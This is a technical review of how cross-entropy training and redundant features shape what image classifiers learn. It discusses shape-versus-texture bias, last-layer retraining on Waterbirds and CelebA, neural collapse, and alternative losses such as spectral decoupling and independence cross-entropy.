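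Two transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored very differently on this test. The one trained on class labels classified 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and solved 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, which learns from images and captions, classified 75.0% of the photographs correctly but solved 77.8% of the pairs. This would be expected if the arrangement of parts is largely redundant on ImageNet, because a network could then classify accurately without using it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since the training data also differed.

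Training on repainted images greatly increased the preference for shape in conflicting images but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained may therefore have reached 81% by ignoring texture or using local outlines, without learning how whole objects fit together.

Models that answer questions about images have an intermediate preference. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that such models chose the shape in 53% to 74% of their answers to the original conflicting images. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move the share as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. A preference for one cue therefore doesn't mean that the other is unavailable to the model.

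Work from 2026 still reports texture preferences in ordinary classifiers. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this preference in standard networks trained on small photographs, and a marked shift towards shape when language guided the training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which also learn what images look like, lean more towards shape. Both papers use images whose shape and texture conflict, so the same doubts apply. *The Shape of Events* (2026) accepts the objection by Burgert and colleagues and describes its own result as a shift in preference. It adds a shuffling test, in which its more shape-oriented networks lost accuracy faster than the baseline.

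### Measuring the redundancy of photographs

The information argument applies fully only when features are redundant, so it matters how redundant the features of natural images are. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, explain a method called partial information decomposition. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of an image, such as its coarse shading and its fine detail. The information they give about the label $Y$ has four components. Redundant information $R$ is available from either part, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ from only one, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together:

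$$I(Y;X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = R + U_2,$$

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives the cost of ignoring $X_2$:

$$I(Y;X_2|X_1) = U_2 + S.$$

The redundant part doesn't appear in this cost, so ignoring $X_2$ is cheap when nearly all of the information is redundant.

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, split images into bands of spatial frequency and trained a separate network on each band. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. On ImageNet photographs, every band gave an accuracy above 60%. One high-frequency band gave 65%, although people could not recognise its images. Bands chosen at random also predicted the label well.

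These accuracies imply a good deal of redundancy between the bands. By Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain a label can be when a classifier is often right, 60% accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes requires at least 5.0 bits of information about the label. Three bands that each allow this accuracy would provide at least 15 bits if their information didn't overlap, but the label has only 9.97 bits. At least 5 bits must therefore repeat what another band provides.

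Ramesh and colleagues also estimated the components directly for CIFAR-10, after splitting the images by how much they vary in each direction. They found much redundant and synergistic information and little unique information outside the directions of greatest variation. The estimate treats images and labels as jointly Gaussian, which the researchers admit could be a poor approximation. Under that assumption, $R$ equals the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$, so the less informative part has no unique information by definition. The accuracies are better evidence of redundancy, but they also show that it is incomplete, since adding higher frequencies to the low ones kept improving accuracy, though by less and less.

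Networks trained on complete photographs depended heavily on low frequencies. Without them, ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to differences in signal size. In CIFAR-10, five of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variation between images, and gradient descent needs many more steps to fit the small signals in the remaining directions. This resembles the preference for larger planted features that Hermann and colleagues observed.

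### Predictive features that people cannot see

Classifiers of photographs also use features that people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature non-robust if a small, deliberate change to the image can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. To test whether such features matter, they altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then changed the label to that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

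In one version, the new class was chosen at random, so the visible content no longer predicted the label. The new networks still correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 87.9% of photographs from a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained on the original photographs. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

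In another version, the original class determined the new one, so every dog might be labeled a cat. Both the visible content and the hidden pattern then predicted the label, much as the shape and the pixel do in shiftMNIST. A network that relied only on the visible content would get almost every ordinary test photograph wrong. The trained networks got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so they had learned the hidden patterns even though the visible content was enough to predict the training labels.

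Not every adversarial example reveals a feature of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The hidden features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are closely linked to visible features.

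A classifier that combines hundreds of image patches, the fingers behind a fish and patterns too faint to see differs from a person, but it does not rely on a narrow set of features. In the test with conflicting cues, people were more one-sided than classifiers, choosing the shape almost every time. Evidence that a classifier is unlike people is therefore not automatically evidence that it is narrow, or the reverse. Jacobsen and colleagues' argument concerns only narrowness. Cross-entropy does not depend on whether people can see a feature, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use these features ourselves if we could recognise them.

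### Testing reliance without a complete list of features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that predict a photograph's class, so nobody can calculate what share of them a network uses. A suppression test covers only the features the researchers thought of, and it can miss a network's reliance on one cue when another makes up for its loss. Burgert and colleagues therefore also removed cues in pairs. With ordinary photographs, accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

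A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the altered images are unlike anything in training. Training a new network on the altered images gives a useful comparison. If the new network can learn from them but the original network fails on them, the images contain predictive features that the original could not use in that form. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, a network trained on one band of fine detail reached 65% accuracy on it, while a network trained on complete photographs did no better than chance when the low frequencies were removed.

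Unfamiliarity may account for some of that difference. Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and another on repainted ones, then tested each on the other kind. The correct class was among the first network's five best guesses for 16.4% of repainted photographs, and among the second network's for 82.6% of ordinary ones. Both networks faced unfamiliar images, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the first network's low score. That network had probably learned too little about the features that survive repainting.

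Accuracy on ordinary photographs can also reveal that a network neglects information. In the comparison by Doshi and colleagues, DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels, classified 84.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.4% for the transformer trained on class labels. The photographs must therefore contain information about the class that the label-trained transformer did not use. But comparing accuracies cannot show whether a network neglects a fully redundant feature.

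## Features that are present in a network but unused by its output

A network that misclassifies a repainted photograph may have learned nothing about the object's shape, or it may represent the shape well in a hidden layer but give it too little weight in the readout. Tests of the output cannot distinguish these cases. The invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues kept the digit's identity in outputs that they did not use for prediction, but an invertible network cannot discard any information about its input. An ordinary network can discard a feature at any layer, so researchers have to examine its hidden layers to find out whether the feature is still there.

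### Retraining only the readout

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, discarded the readout and froze the remaining layers. They fitted a new linear readout to a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. For Waterbirds, this dataset had equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. If the new readout does better, the frozen layers already held the information in a form that a linear readout can use.

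The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group of test images when they are grouped by class and shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of 4,795 images show a bird against the wrong background. On a test set with the same proportions, a network that used only the background would have an overall accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Worst group, original readout | Worst group, new readout |
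|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a social or religious group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These results are close to those of group DRO, which reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Group DRO trains the whole network to lower the loss on its worst group and requires a group label for every training example. The new readouts lowered average accuracy (from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds), because the background helps identify the bird when the two usually match.

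The networks could not have learned these features from the balanced data alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

"Unused" is also too strong a word for the bird in Waterbirds. The output depended on the bird, but the background outweighed it when the two disagreed. In one version of the dataset, every training bird had a matching background. The network trained on that version classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained on birds against grey got 95.5%. For a network trained on the ordinary version, the logits for a whole picture were roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

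### What pretraining supplies

All the networks in the table had earlier training on other data. Kirichenko and colleagues separated its contribution for the two image datasets, again reporting worst-group accuracy with a new readout:

| Data used to train the hidden layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
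| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The Waterbirds result mostly reflects features learned from ImageNet. A network trained only on ImageNet did nearly as well as one also trained on Waterbirds, while a network trained only on Waterbirds barely beat guessing. This matters for the version of the dataset in which the background determines every training label, making the bird fully redundant. A new readout raised worst-group accuracy there from 31.9% to 89.9%, but the ImageNet features alone give about the same accuracy.

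Networks trained on CelebA learned hair colour, as the argument from mutual information predicts. Blond women make up 14% of the images, other women 44%, blond men 1% and other men 41%. The label therefore has an entropy of 0.61 bits. Gender provides only 0.08 bits of this, and hair colour adds the remaining 0.53. The low worst-group accuracy before retraining comes from how the readout treats the rare blond men.

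In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO and similar methods learn better features or only better readouts. They added satellite photographs and chest X-rays to the test data, which look little like ImageNet pictures. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%, but with new readouts they scored 91.1% and 90.0%. On all six datasets, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had new readouts.

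Weight decay also affected accuracy differently before and after retraining. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best, and the highest afterward. The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network with a larger pretraining dataset, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after it. On the other datasets, further training improved the features. A new readout usually helped, but it often failed to improve the X-ray networks, apparently because their original readout already weighted the features well.

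Ordinary training can also produce features that are useful for kinds of image the network was not trained on. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, leaving out one domain. They then froze the network and fitted a linear readout with labelled examples from every domain, including the one left out. They call this "cheating" because a real user would have no labelled examples from that domain, but it measures how well a linear readout of the features can do. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods and usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains. The same kind of readout did not reliably do well on the pretrained network without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had improved the features.

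Refitting the readout does not recover everything. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ordinary ResNet-50's readout on repainted photographs, which raised its share of shape answers on the images with conflicting cues only from 21.4% to 34.0%. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained entirely on repainted photographs reached 81%, so much of the difference must lie in the layers below the readout.

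### When the feature is missing

Testing the claim about cross-entropy requires a fully redundant feature and a network without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues met both conditions using Shah and colleagues' two-part images, which show a 0 or 1 above a car or truck. They also used versions with a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the training label, the networks again relied on it completely. New readouts could still classify the bottom half well when it showed digits or clothes.

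A new readout can do well on the bottom half even if the network never saw it in training, so those results alone don't show that the networks had learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted new readouts for the bottom half. These reached accuracies of 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks trained on complete images did about equally well on clothes and vehicles, so seeing thousands of coats and trucks had apparently taught them almost nothing about either. They reached 99% on digits, so training had taught them something about those.

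The outcome changed when the top digit was wrong in just 1% of training images. The bottom half then added 0.08 bits about the label, and networks learned it well enough to beat the comparison networks on all three kinds of image. Their decoded accuracy nearly matched that of networks trained on the bottom halves alone. A feature that adds even a little information can therefore become highly decodable after long enough training (here, 500 passes through the data).

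Another test used coloured digits in five classes, with colour determining the label. Worst-group accuracy was zero, and a new readout raised it to 77.3%. This result is harder to interpret because handwritten digits are easy to classify even from raw pixels. The hidden layers may simply have preserved the shape information in the input.

Training can also weaken a redundant feature, as Hermann and Lampinen found for shape when colour predicted the same label. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) finds a milder effect in a theoretical analysis of a simpler, two-layer convolutional network. The network learns the shortcut quickly, while its response to the reliable feature stays almost where it was at initialisation, so it neither learns nor erases that feature.

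### Neural collapse and the choice of loss

Long training gives a more general reason to expect features to disappear. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and continued well after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The last-layer activations of each class converged towards a single point. If $h_{i,c}$ is the activation vector for example $i$ of class $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the average for that class, then the variation within classes shrinks towards zero:

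$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\left[(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}\right] \to 0.$$

Measured from the average of all examples, the $C$ class averages become equally long vectors, with the same angle between every pair. The cosine of that angle approaches

$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

which spreads the classes as far apart as possible. Two classes point in opposite directions, and ten classes are about 96 degrees from one another. The readout's weights line up with the class averages, so the network picks the class whose average is nearest. This pattern is called neural collapse.

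If the collapse were complete, the last layer would hold only the class of each training image. Cross-entropy does not require this, since examples of one class can lie anywhere as long as the readout gives them the right probabilities. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the collapse depends on conditions including the number of parameters, the loss and the course of optimisation. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that test images did not collapse in the same way as training images, and that more collapse on the training set could accompany worse results on test images and new tasks.

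Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses by how far they push a ResNet-50 in this direction on ImageNet. Their index of class separation is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between examples of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all examples. Complete collapse gives 1. They then froze the networks and fitted new readouts for eight other tasks, one of which was to tell models of car apart. Five of the nine losses show the pattern:

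| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% |
| Cross-entropy with slightly softened labels | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% |
| Cross-entropy on cosine similarities | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% |

Plain cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the least separation, but its features transferred best on most tasks. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and transfer was −0.93. Changing only the temperature of the cosine loss produced the same trade-off. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, separation rose from 0.24 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%.

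Every alternative loss in the comparison discarded more information than cross-entropy, which counts against singling out cross-entropy as the loss that discards information. The test is indirect, though. Many details that distinguish two car models don't help identify an ImageNet class, so transfer measures how much information survives beyond the label, and redundant features are only part of that. The choice of loss also affected only the last few layers. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on the new tasks, the original loss made little difference.

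### Finer classes than the labels

A layer can still distinguish classes that were merged for training, even after neural collapse. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it showed neural collapse. The little variation that remained within each pair still formed two clusters. The researchers split these automatically, without the original labels, and fitted a linear readout to the ten resulting groups. After they matched each group to a class, the readout classified more than 93% of test photographs correctly, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

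A feature can still be decodable when a class appears to have collapsed. Suppose one unit is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and another is +0.01 or −0.01 depending on whether the picture shows an airplane or a dog. The second unit accounts for 0.01% of the variance, so each class looks like a single point. A new readout can still separate airplanes from dogs perfectly if it gives that unit a large enough weight.

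Airplanes and dogs have little in common, so a network has to detect each of them to put both in the same class, which may be why they form two clusters. Merged classes are therefore not quite a case of redundancy. The results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups, fit this explanation. A network trained on the group labels mixed up bicycles and motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the groups were random, the original classes were much easier to separate. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

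### Why a feature can survive without an incentive

Features that the output doesn't use are often present before training starts. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave an untrained network 32 binary inputs. A linear decoder recovered one of these inputs from the last hidden layer correctly at least 98% of the time. Cross-entropy does not penalise such a feature, so training may leave it in place.

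Weight decay tends to remove features that the output doesn't use. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, which fall within the settings that Papyan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves about every 1,400 steps, or every three to four passes through the data. An unused feature that lasts for hundreds of passes therefore probably shares weights with features that the output uses. Normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's activity, can also cancel some of the shrinkage.

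Features that predict the label can gain strength early, while the loss is still high, even if they turn out to be unnecessary. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, the activations first formed ten clusters, one for each kind of object, whether the network was learning 5 labels or 20. They regrouped by label only later. For a network with one hidden layer and data in four clusters that share two labels, the paper proves that clusters with the same label are still far apart in the hidden layer after a limited amount of training. The proof uses a linear loss, which approximates cross-entropy while the network's scores are small.

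### What probes miss

A decoder can overstate how well a network has learned a feature, as happened with the networks trained only on top digits, and measures of the feature's strength can understate it. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two independent features through separate outputs, so that both served the same role in the task. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments of this kind, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

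The hard feature accounted for only a small share of the variance, but it still controlled the network's answer about that feature. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with one feature changed the network's answer about that feature but not the other, and the hard feature needed a much smaller shift. Ranking features by variance would have led to the wrong conclusion that the hard feature hardly mattered.

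Part of this bias comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over different directions. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones, even when the network output both without error. No fixed rule determines which features dominate. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour more strongly than shape, while ResNets trained on the same images represented shape more strongly, even though they also learned shape more slowly than colour.

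Comparisons between networks can miss features with little variance. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, while networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to one another. A readout fitted to few examples, with a penalty on large weights, will probably also tend to miss features with little variance, so retraining a readout can underestimate what a layer represents.

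Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as the limiting case. It allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a decoder without the key would recover nothing from the intermediate steps, even though the result depends on them. Like Harding, they count a pattern of activity as a representation only if it is decodable and causally effective.

### The layer and the measure

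The claim that cross-entropy gives no incentive to represent every class-relevant feature is best supported if "represent" means that the logits rely on the feature. When a shortcut fully predicts the class, networks often base their answers on it alone. The last hidden layer can still contain the other features, and researchers have repeatedly recovered them from it by training a new readout.

The better-supported claim about hidden layers is that training may add little of a fully redundant feature beyond what the network would have had anyway from its initial weights, its pretraining or learning other features. Testing this requires a comparison with a network that had no chance to learn the feature. In the two-part images, that comparison supported the claim for clothes and vehicles but went against it for digits.

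## Experiments that change the loss function

If cross-entropy causes narrow learning, the same network trained on the same data with a suitable different loss should rely on more of the features that predict the label. Jacobsen and colleagues tried this with a loss they designed. Later researchers tried penalizing confident scores and rewarding diverse features, while those working on the information bottleneck had nearly the opposite aim.

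### A second classifier for the ignored outputs

In their invertible network, a few outputs, $z_s$, serve as the logits, and the rest, $z_n$, have no effect on the prediction. Independence cross-entropy adds a second classifier, $D$, which predicts the label from the ignored outputs. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\phi$ for those of $D$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y|z_s) + \log D_\phi(y|z_n)\right].$$

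The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the log of the probability that $D$ gives to the correct label. Training adjusts $D$ to raise this term and adjusts the network to lower it. If the ignored outputs identify every digit, $D$ can bring the term close to zero. If they carry no information about the digit, $D$ does best by giving each digit a probability of one tenth, which makes the term −2.30 nats. Removing the digit's identity from the ignored outputs can therefore lower the loss by up to 2.30 nats, but would not affect plain cross-entropy.

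The method depends on the network being invertible, so that it has to keep the digit's shape somewhere in its outputs. An ordinary network could discard the shape in an early layer, leaving no information about it for $D$ to use. In their experiments, Jacobsen and colleagues also added a likelihood term that encourages the ignored outputs to be independent of the logits.

### A theorem with a gap

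The paper's Theorem 6 concerns data that have changed since training. It assumes that training has removed all label information from the ignored outputs, and that the change does not add any:

$$I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n) = 0, \qquad I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_n) \le I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n).$$

It concludes that the logits still carry all the information about the label that the original images did:

$$I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s) = I_{\text{train}}(y;x).$$

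Mutual information cannot be negative, so the assumptions require the ignored outputs to have exactly zero information about the label after the shift. Royer calls this a strong constraint, and it can easily fail. Suppose, as a toy example, that an image consists of a pixel and a shape, both equal to the label in training. An invertible network can use the pixel as its score and output shape minus pixel as the ignored part. The ignored part is then zero on every training image, so $D$ learns nothing from it, and the network can minimise the new loss while relying on the pixel alone. If the pixel is missing at test time, the ignored output equals the shape and reveals the label. Whether the second assumption holds therefore depends on which network training has found, as well as on the shift.

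The proof has a gap even when both assumptions hold. It starts from the chain rule,

$$I_{\text{shift}}(y;x) = I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_n) + I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s|z_n),$$

where the first term on the right is zero. It then replaces $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s|z_n)$ with $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_s)$, on the grounds that $z_n$ carries no information about the label. That does not follow. If $z_s$ and $z_n$ are independent fair bits and the label is their XOR (1 when exactly one of them is 1), they behave like the two coins in the earlier example: $z_s$ is uninformative alone but provides a full bit once $z_n$ is known.

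A shift can produce this situation even after perfect training. Suppose $z_s$ equals the label in training and $z_n$ is unrelated to both. In the shifted data, $z_s$ equals the label when $z_n$ is 0 and its opposite when $z_n$ is 1. Both assumptions hold, but the logits now carry no information about the label. The proof must also assume that $I_{\text{shift}}(y;z_n|z_s)$ is zero. The likelihood term is meant to make the two sets of outputs independent, but that is not enough, because the two bits in this example are already independent.

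The proof also reaches a conclusion about the information in the shifted images, while the theorem is about the original images. A shift that replaced every image with a blank one would meet both assumptions but leave no information for the logits to carry. A correct version of the theorem would therefore have to assume that the shifted images are as informative as the originals.

In practice, training did not meet the first assumption either. On ordinary MNIST, a classifier fitted to the ignored outputs had a test error of 27.7%, compared with 0.34% after training with plain cross-entropy. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that their loss had removed most of the label information. But guessing would give an error of about 90%, and for a classifier with an error rate $e$, Fano's inequality gives

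$$H(Y|z_n) \le h(e) + e \log_2 9,$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. For $e = 0.277$, the right side is $0.85 + 0.88 = 1.73$ bits. The ignored outputs therefore kept at least 1.6 of the label's 3.32 bits, and possibly much more.

### Results on shiftMNIST

The theorem's problems don't prevent the loss from being useful. Jacobsen and colleagues tested it on binary shiftMNIST and on a second version, in which each digit has its own kind of background texture in training and the textures are random at test time. The table gives the error on the changed test images:

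| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

With the architecture fixed, the new loss reduced the error by 22 percentage points in the first test and 14 in the second. The paper's main reported gains, roughly 38 and 28 points, are measured against an ordinary ResNet, so they also include the effect of switching to an invertible network. That switch alone reduced the error by 17 and 14 points.

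This is some of the most direct evidence for the original claim, because the planted features were redundant and the new loss made networks rely more on the digit's shape. It doesn't show that cross-entropy was the main cause of the problem, because an added incentive can also counteract a bias that comes from the architecture or the optimiser. The comparison also includes the likelihood term, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the second classifier. As Royer notes, the paper has results for the loss only on MNIST.

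### Penalties on confident scores

Spectral decoupling, the remedy from *Gradient Starvation*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's score. For two classes and a margin $m$, the loss on one example becomes

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2.$$

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has its minimum at a finite margin, where $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that margin is 3.4, which gives the correct class a probability of 97%.

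In the earlier calculation with two training examples and two features, strengthening the first feature under weight decay sharply reduced the response to the second. With spectral decoupling, both examples settle at a margin of 3.4 and the responses to the two features stay at 4.0 and 2.6, however strong the features are. The response to the second feature persists because the first feature alone cannot give both examples the same margin.

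Spectral decoupling does not have this effect when each feature determines the label in the same way on every example. In the toy data, where one feature is twice as large as the other, the new loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same for every combination of weights that gives that margin. Gradient descent still gets 20% of the margin from the weaker feature in the plain linear model, and about 0.4% in the model with squared weights that start at 0.0001. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) also states that the method requires data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly.

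*Gradient Starvation* compares cross-entropy with spectral decoupling on coloured digits with 25% label noise. The colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time at test. The network trained with cross-entropy got 23.7% of the test images right, and the one trained with spectral decoupling got 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale digits got 73.0%. When the digits were removed and only the colours remained, both coloured-digit networks followed the colour and got 9.4% right. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident in these predictions, which let the shape outweigh the colour when both were present.

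The gain in breadth is real, but the training labels could not have justified it. If colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape 75%, a classifier that fits the training distribution well should follow colour whenever the two disagree. Spectral decoupling lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. The researchers used the test environment to choose the settings for every method, and they treat the result only as evidence that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

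### Margin control

*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* explains the benefit of spectral decoupling differently. When a network relies on a shortcut, it has large margins on examples that agree with the shortcut and small margins on the exceptions. Cross-entropy allows this difference to persist as long as all the margins keep growing. A loss with its minimum at a fixed margin favours equal margins. In the paper's linear data, a model can equalise its margins only by relying on the perfect feature alone.

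The paper calls losses of this kind margin control and tests four of them, including spectral decoupling:

| Loss | Loss on an example with margin $m$ | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$ | 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$ |
| Logarithmic penalty | $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \lambda\log(1+m^2)$ | 5.7 for $\lambda=0.01$ |
| Damped loss | $\log(1+e^{-m'})$, with $m' = m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))$ | $1.28\,T$ |
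| Stitched loss | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ up to $m=u$, then its mirror image | $u$ |

On the linear data, test accuracy was close to 100% with the damped loss, versus less than 40% with cross-entropy. Spectral decoupling also worked, although the data violate an assumption in the theory that *Gradient Starvation* used to derive it. The uniform-margin account explains the results for all four losses.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets. The researchers tuned each method twice, first with validation data that identified the shortcut, then without that information. "Train twice" refers to Just Train Twice, a rival method that uses one network to find which examples to weight more heavily when training a second.

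| Method | CelebA (with / without) | Waterbirds (with / without) | CivilComments (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Train twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
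| Stitched loss | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

Every margin-control loss did better than cross-entropy on every dataset, though each figure averages only two runs. Their advantage over Just Train Twice was clearest when the researchers had no labels for the shortcut.

These results also test spectral decoupling independently. *Gradient Starvation* had reported that the method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, using a version with four settings tuned separately for the two classes. The later paper found a similar final accuracy, 81.4%, but a much smaller gain, because its cross-entropy network already reached 72.8%. Changing the learning rate and weight decay could shift that network's accuracy by more than 20 points. The best cross-entropy network had a similar loss on examples that agreed with the shortcut and on the exceptions, so the paper suggests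 that these settings can have much the same effect as margin control. If so, much of the original gain came from comparing carefully tuned spectral decoupling with poorly tuned cross-entropy training.

The right penalty strength also varies greatly between datasets. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), a comparison of several such methods, used a penalty 10,000 times stronger on CelebA than on a version of MNIST with planted biases. A method that needs this much tuning is hard to use when nobody knows which shortcut to look for.

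None of the four losses rewards information beyond the label. In binary shiftMNIST, a network can give every training image exactly the preferred margin by using the pixel alone, so learning the shape cannot lower the loss further. Margin control can lead training away from an imperfect shortcut, but the original argument about redundant features applies to it as much as to cross-entropy. Changing the loss also isn't always the most effective remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues reached higher worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA by keeping hidden layers trained with ordinary cross-entropy and retraining only the readout on balanced data.

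### Rewards for reconstructable features

A loss can reward redundant features if it has a target other than the label. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, require the logits to contain enough information to reconstruct the layer before them. If $f(x)$ is the last hidden layer and $W$ the readout, they add the penalty

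$$\left\| f(x) - T\!\left(W^{\top} f(x)\right) \right\|,$$

where $T$ is a second map that learns to rebuild the layer from the logits.

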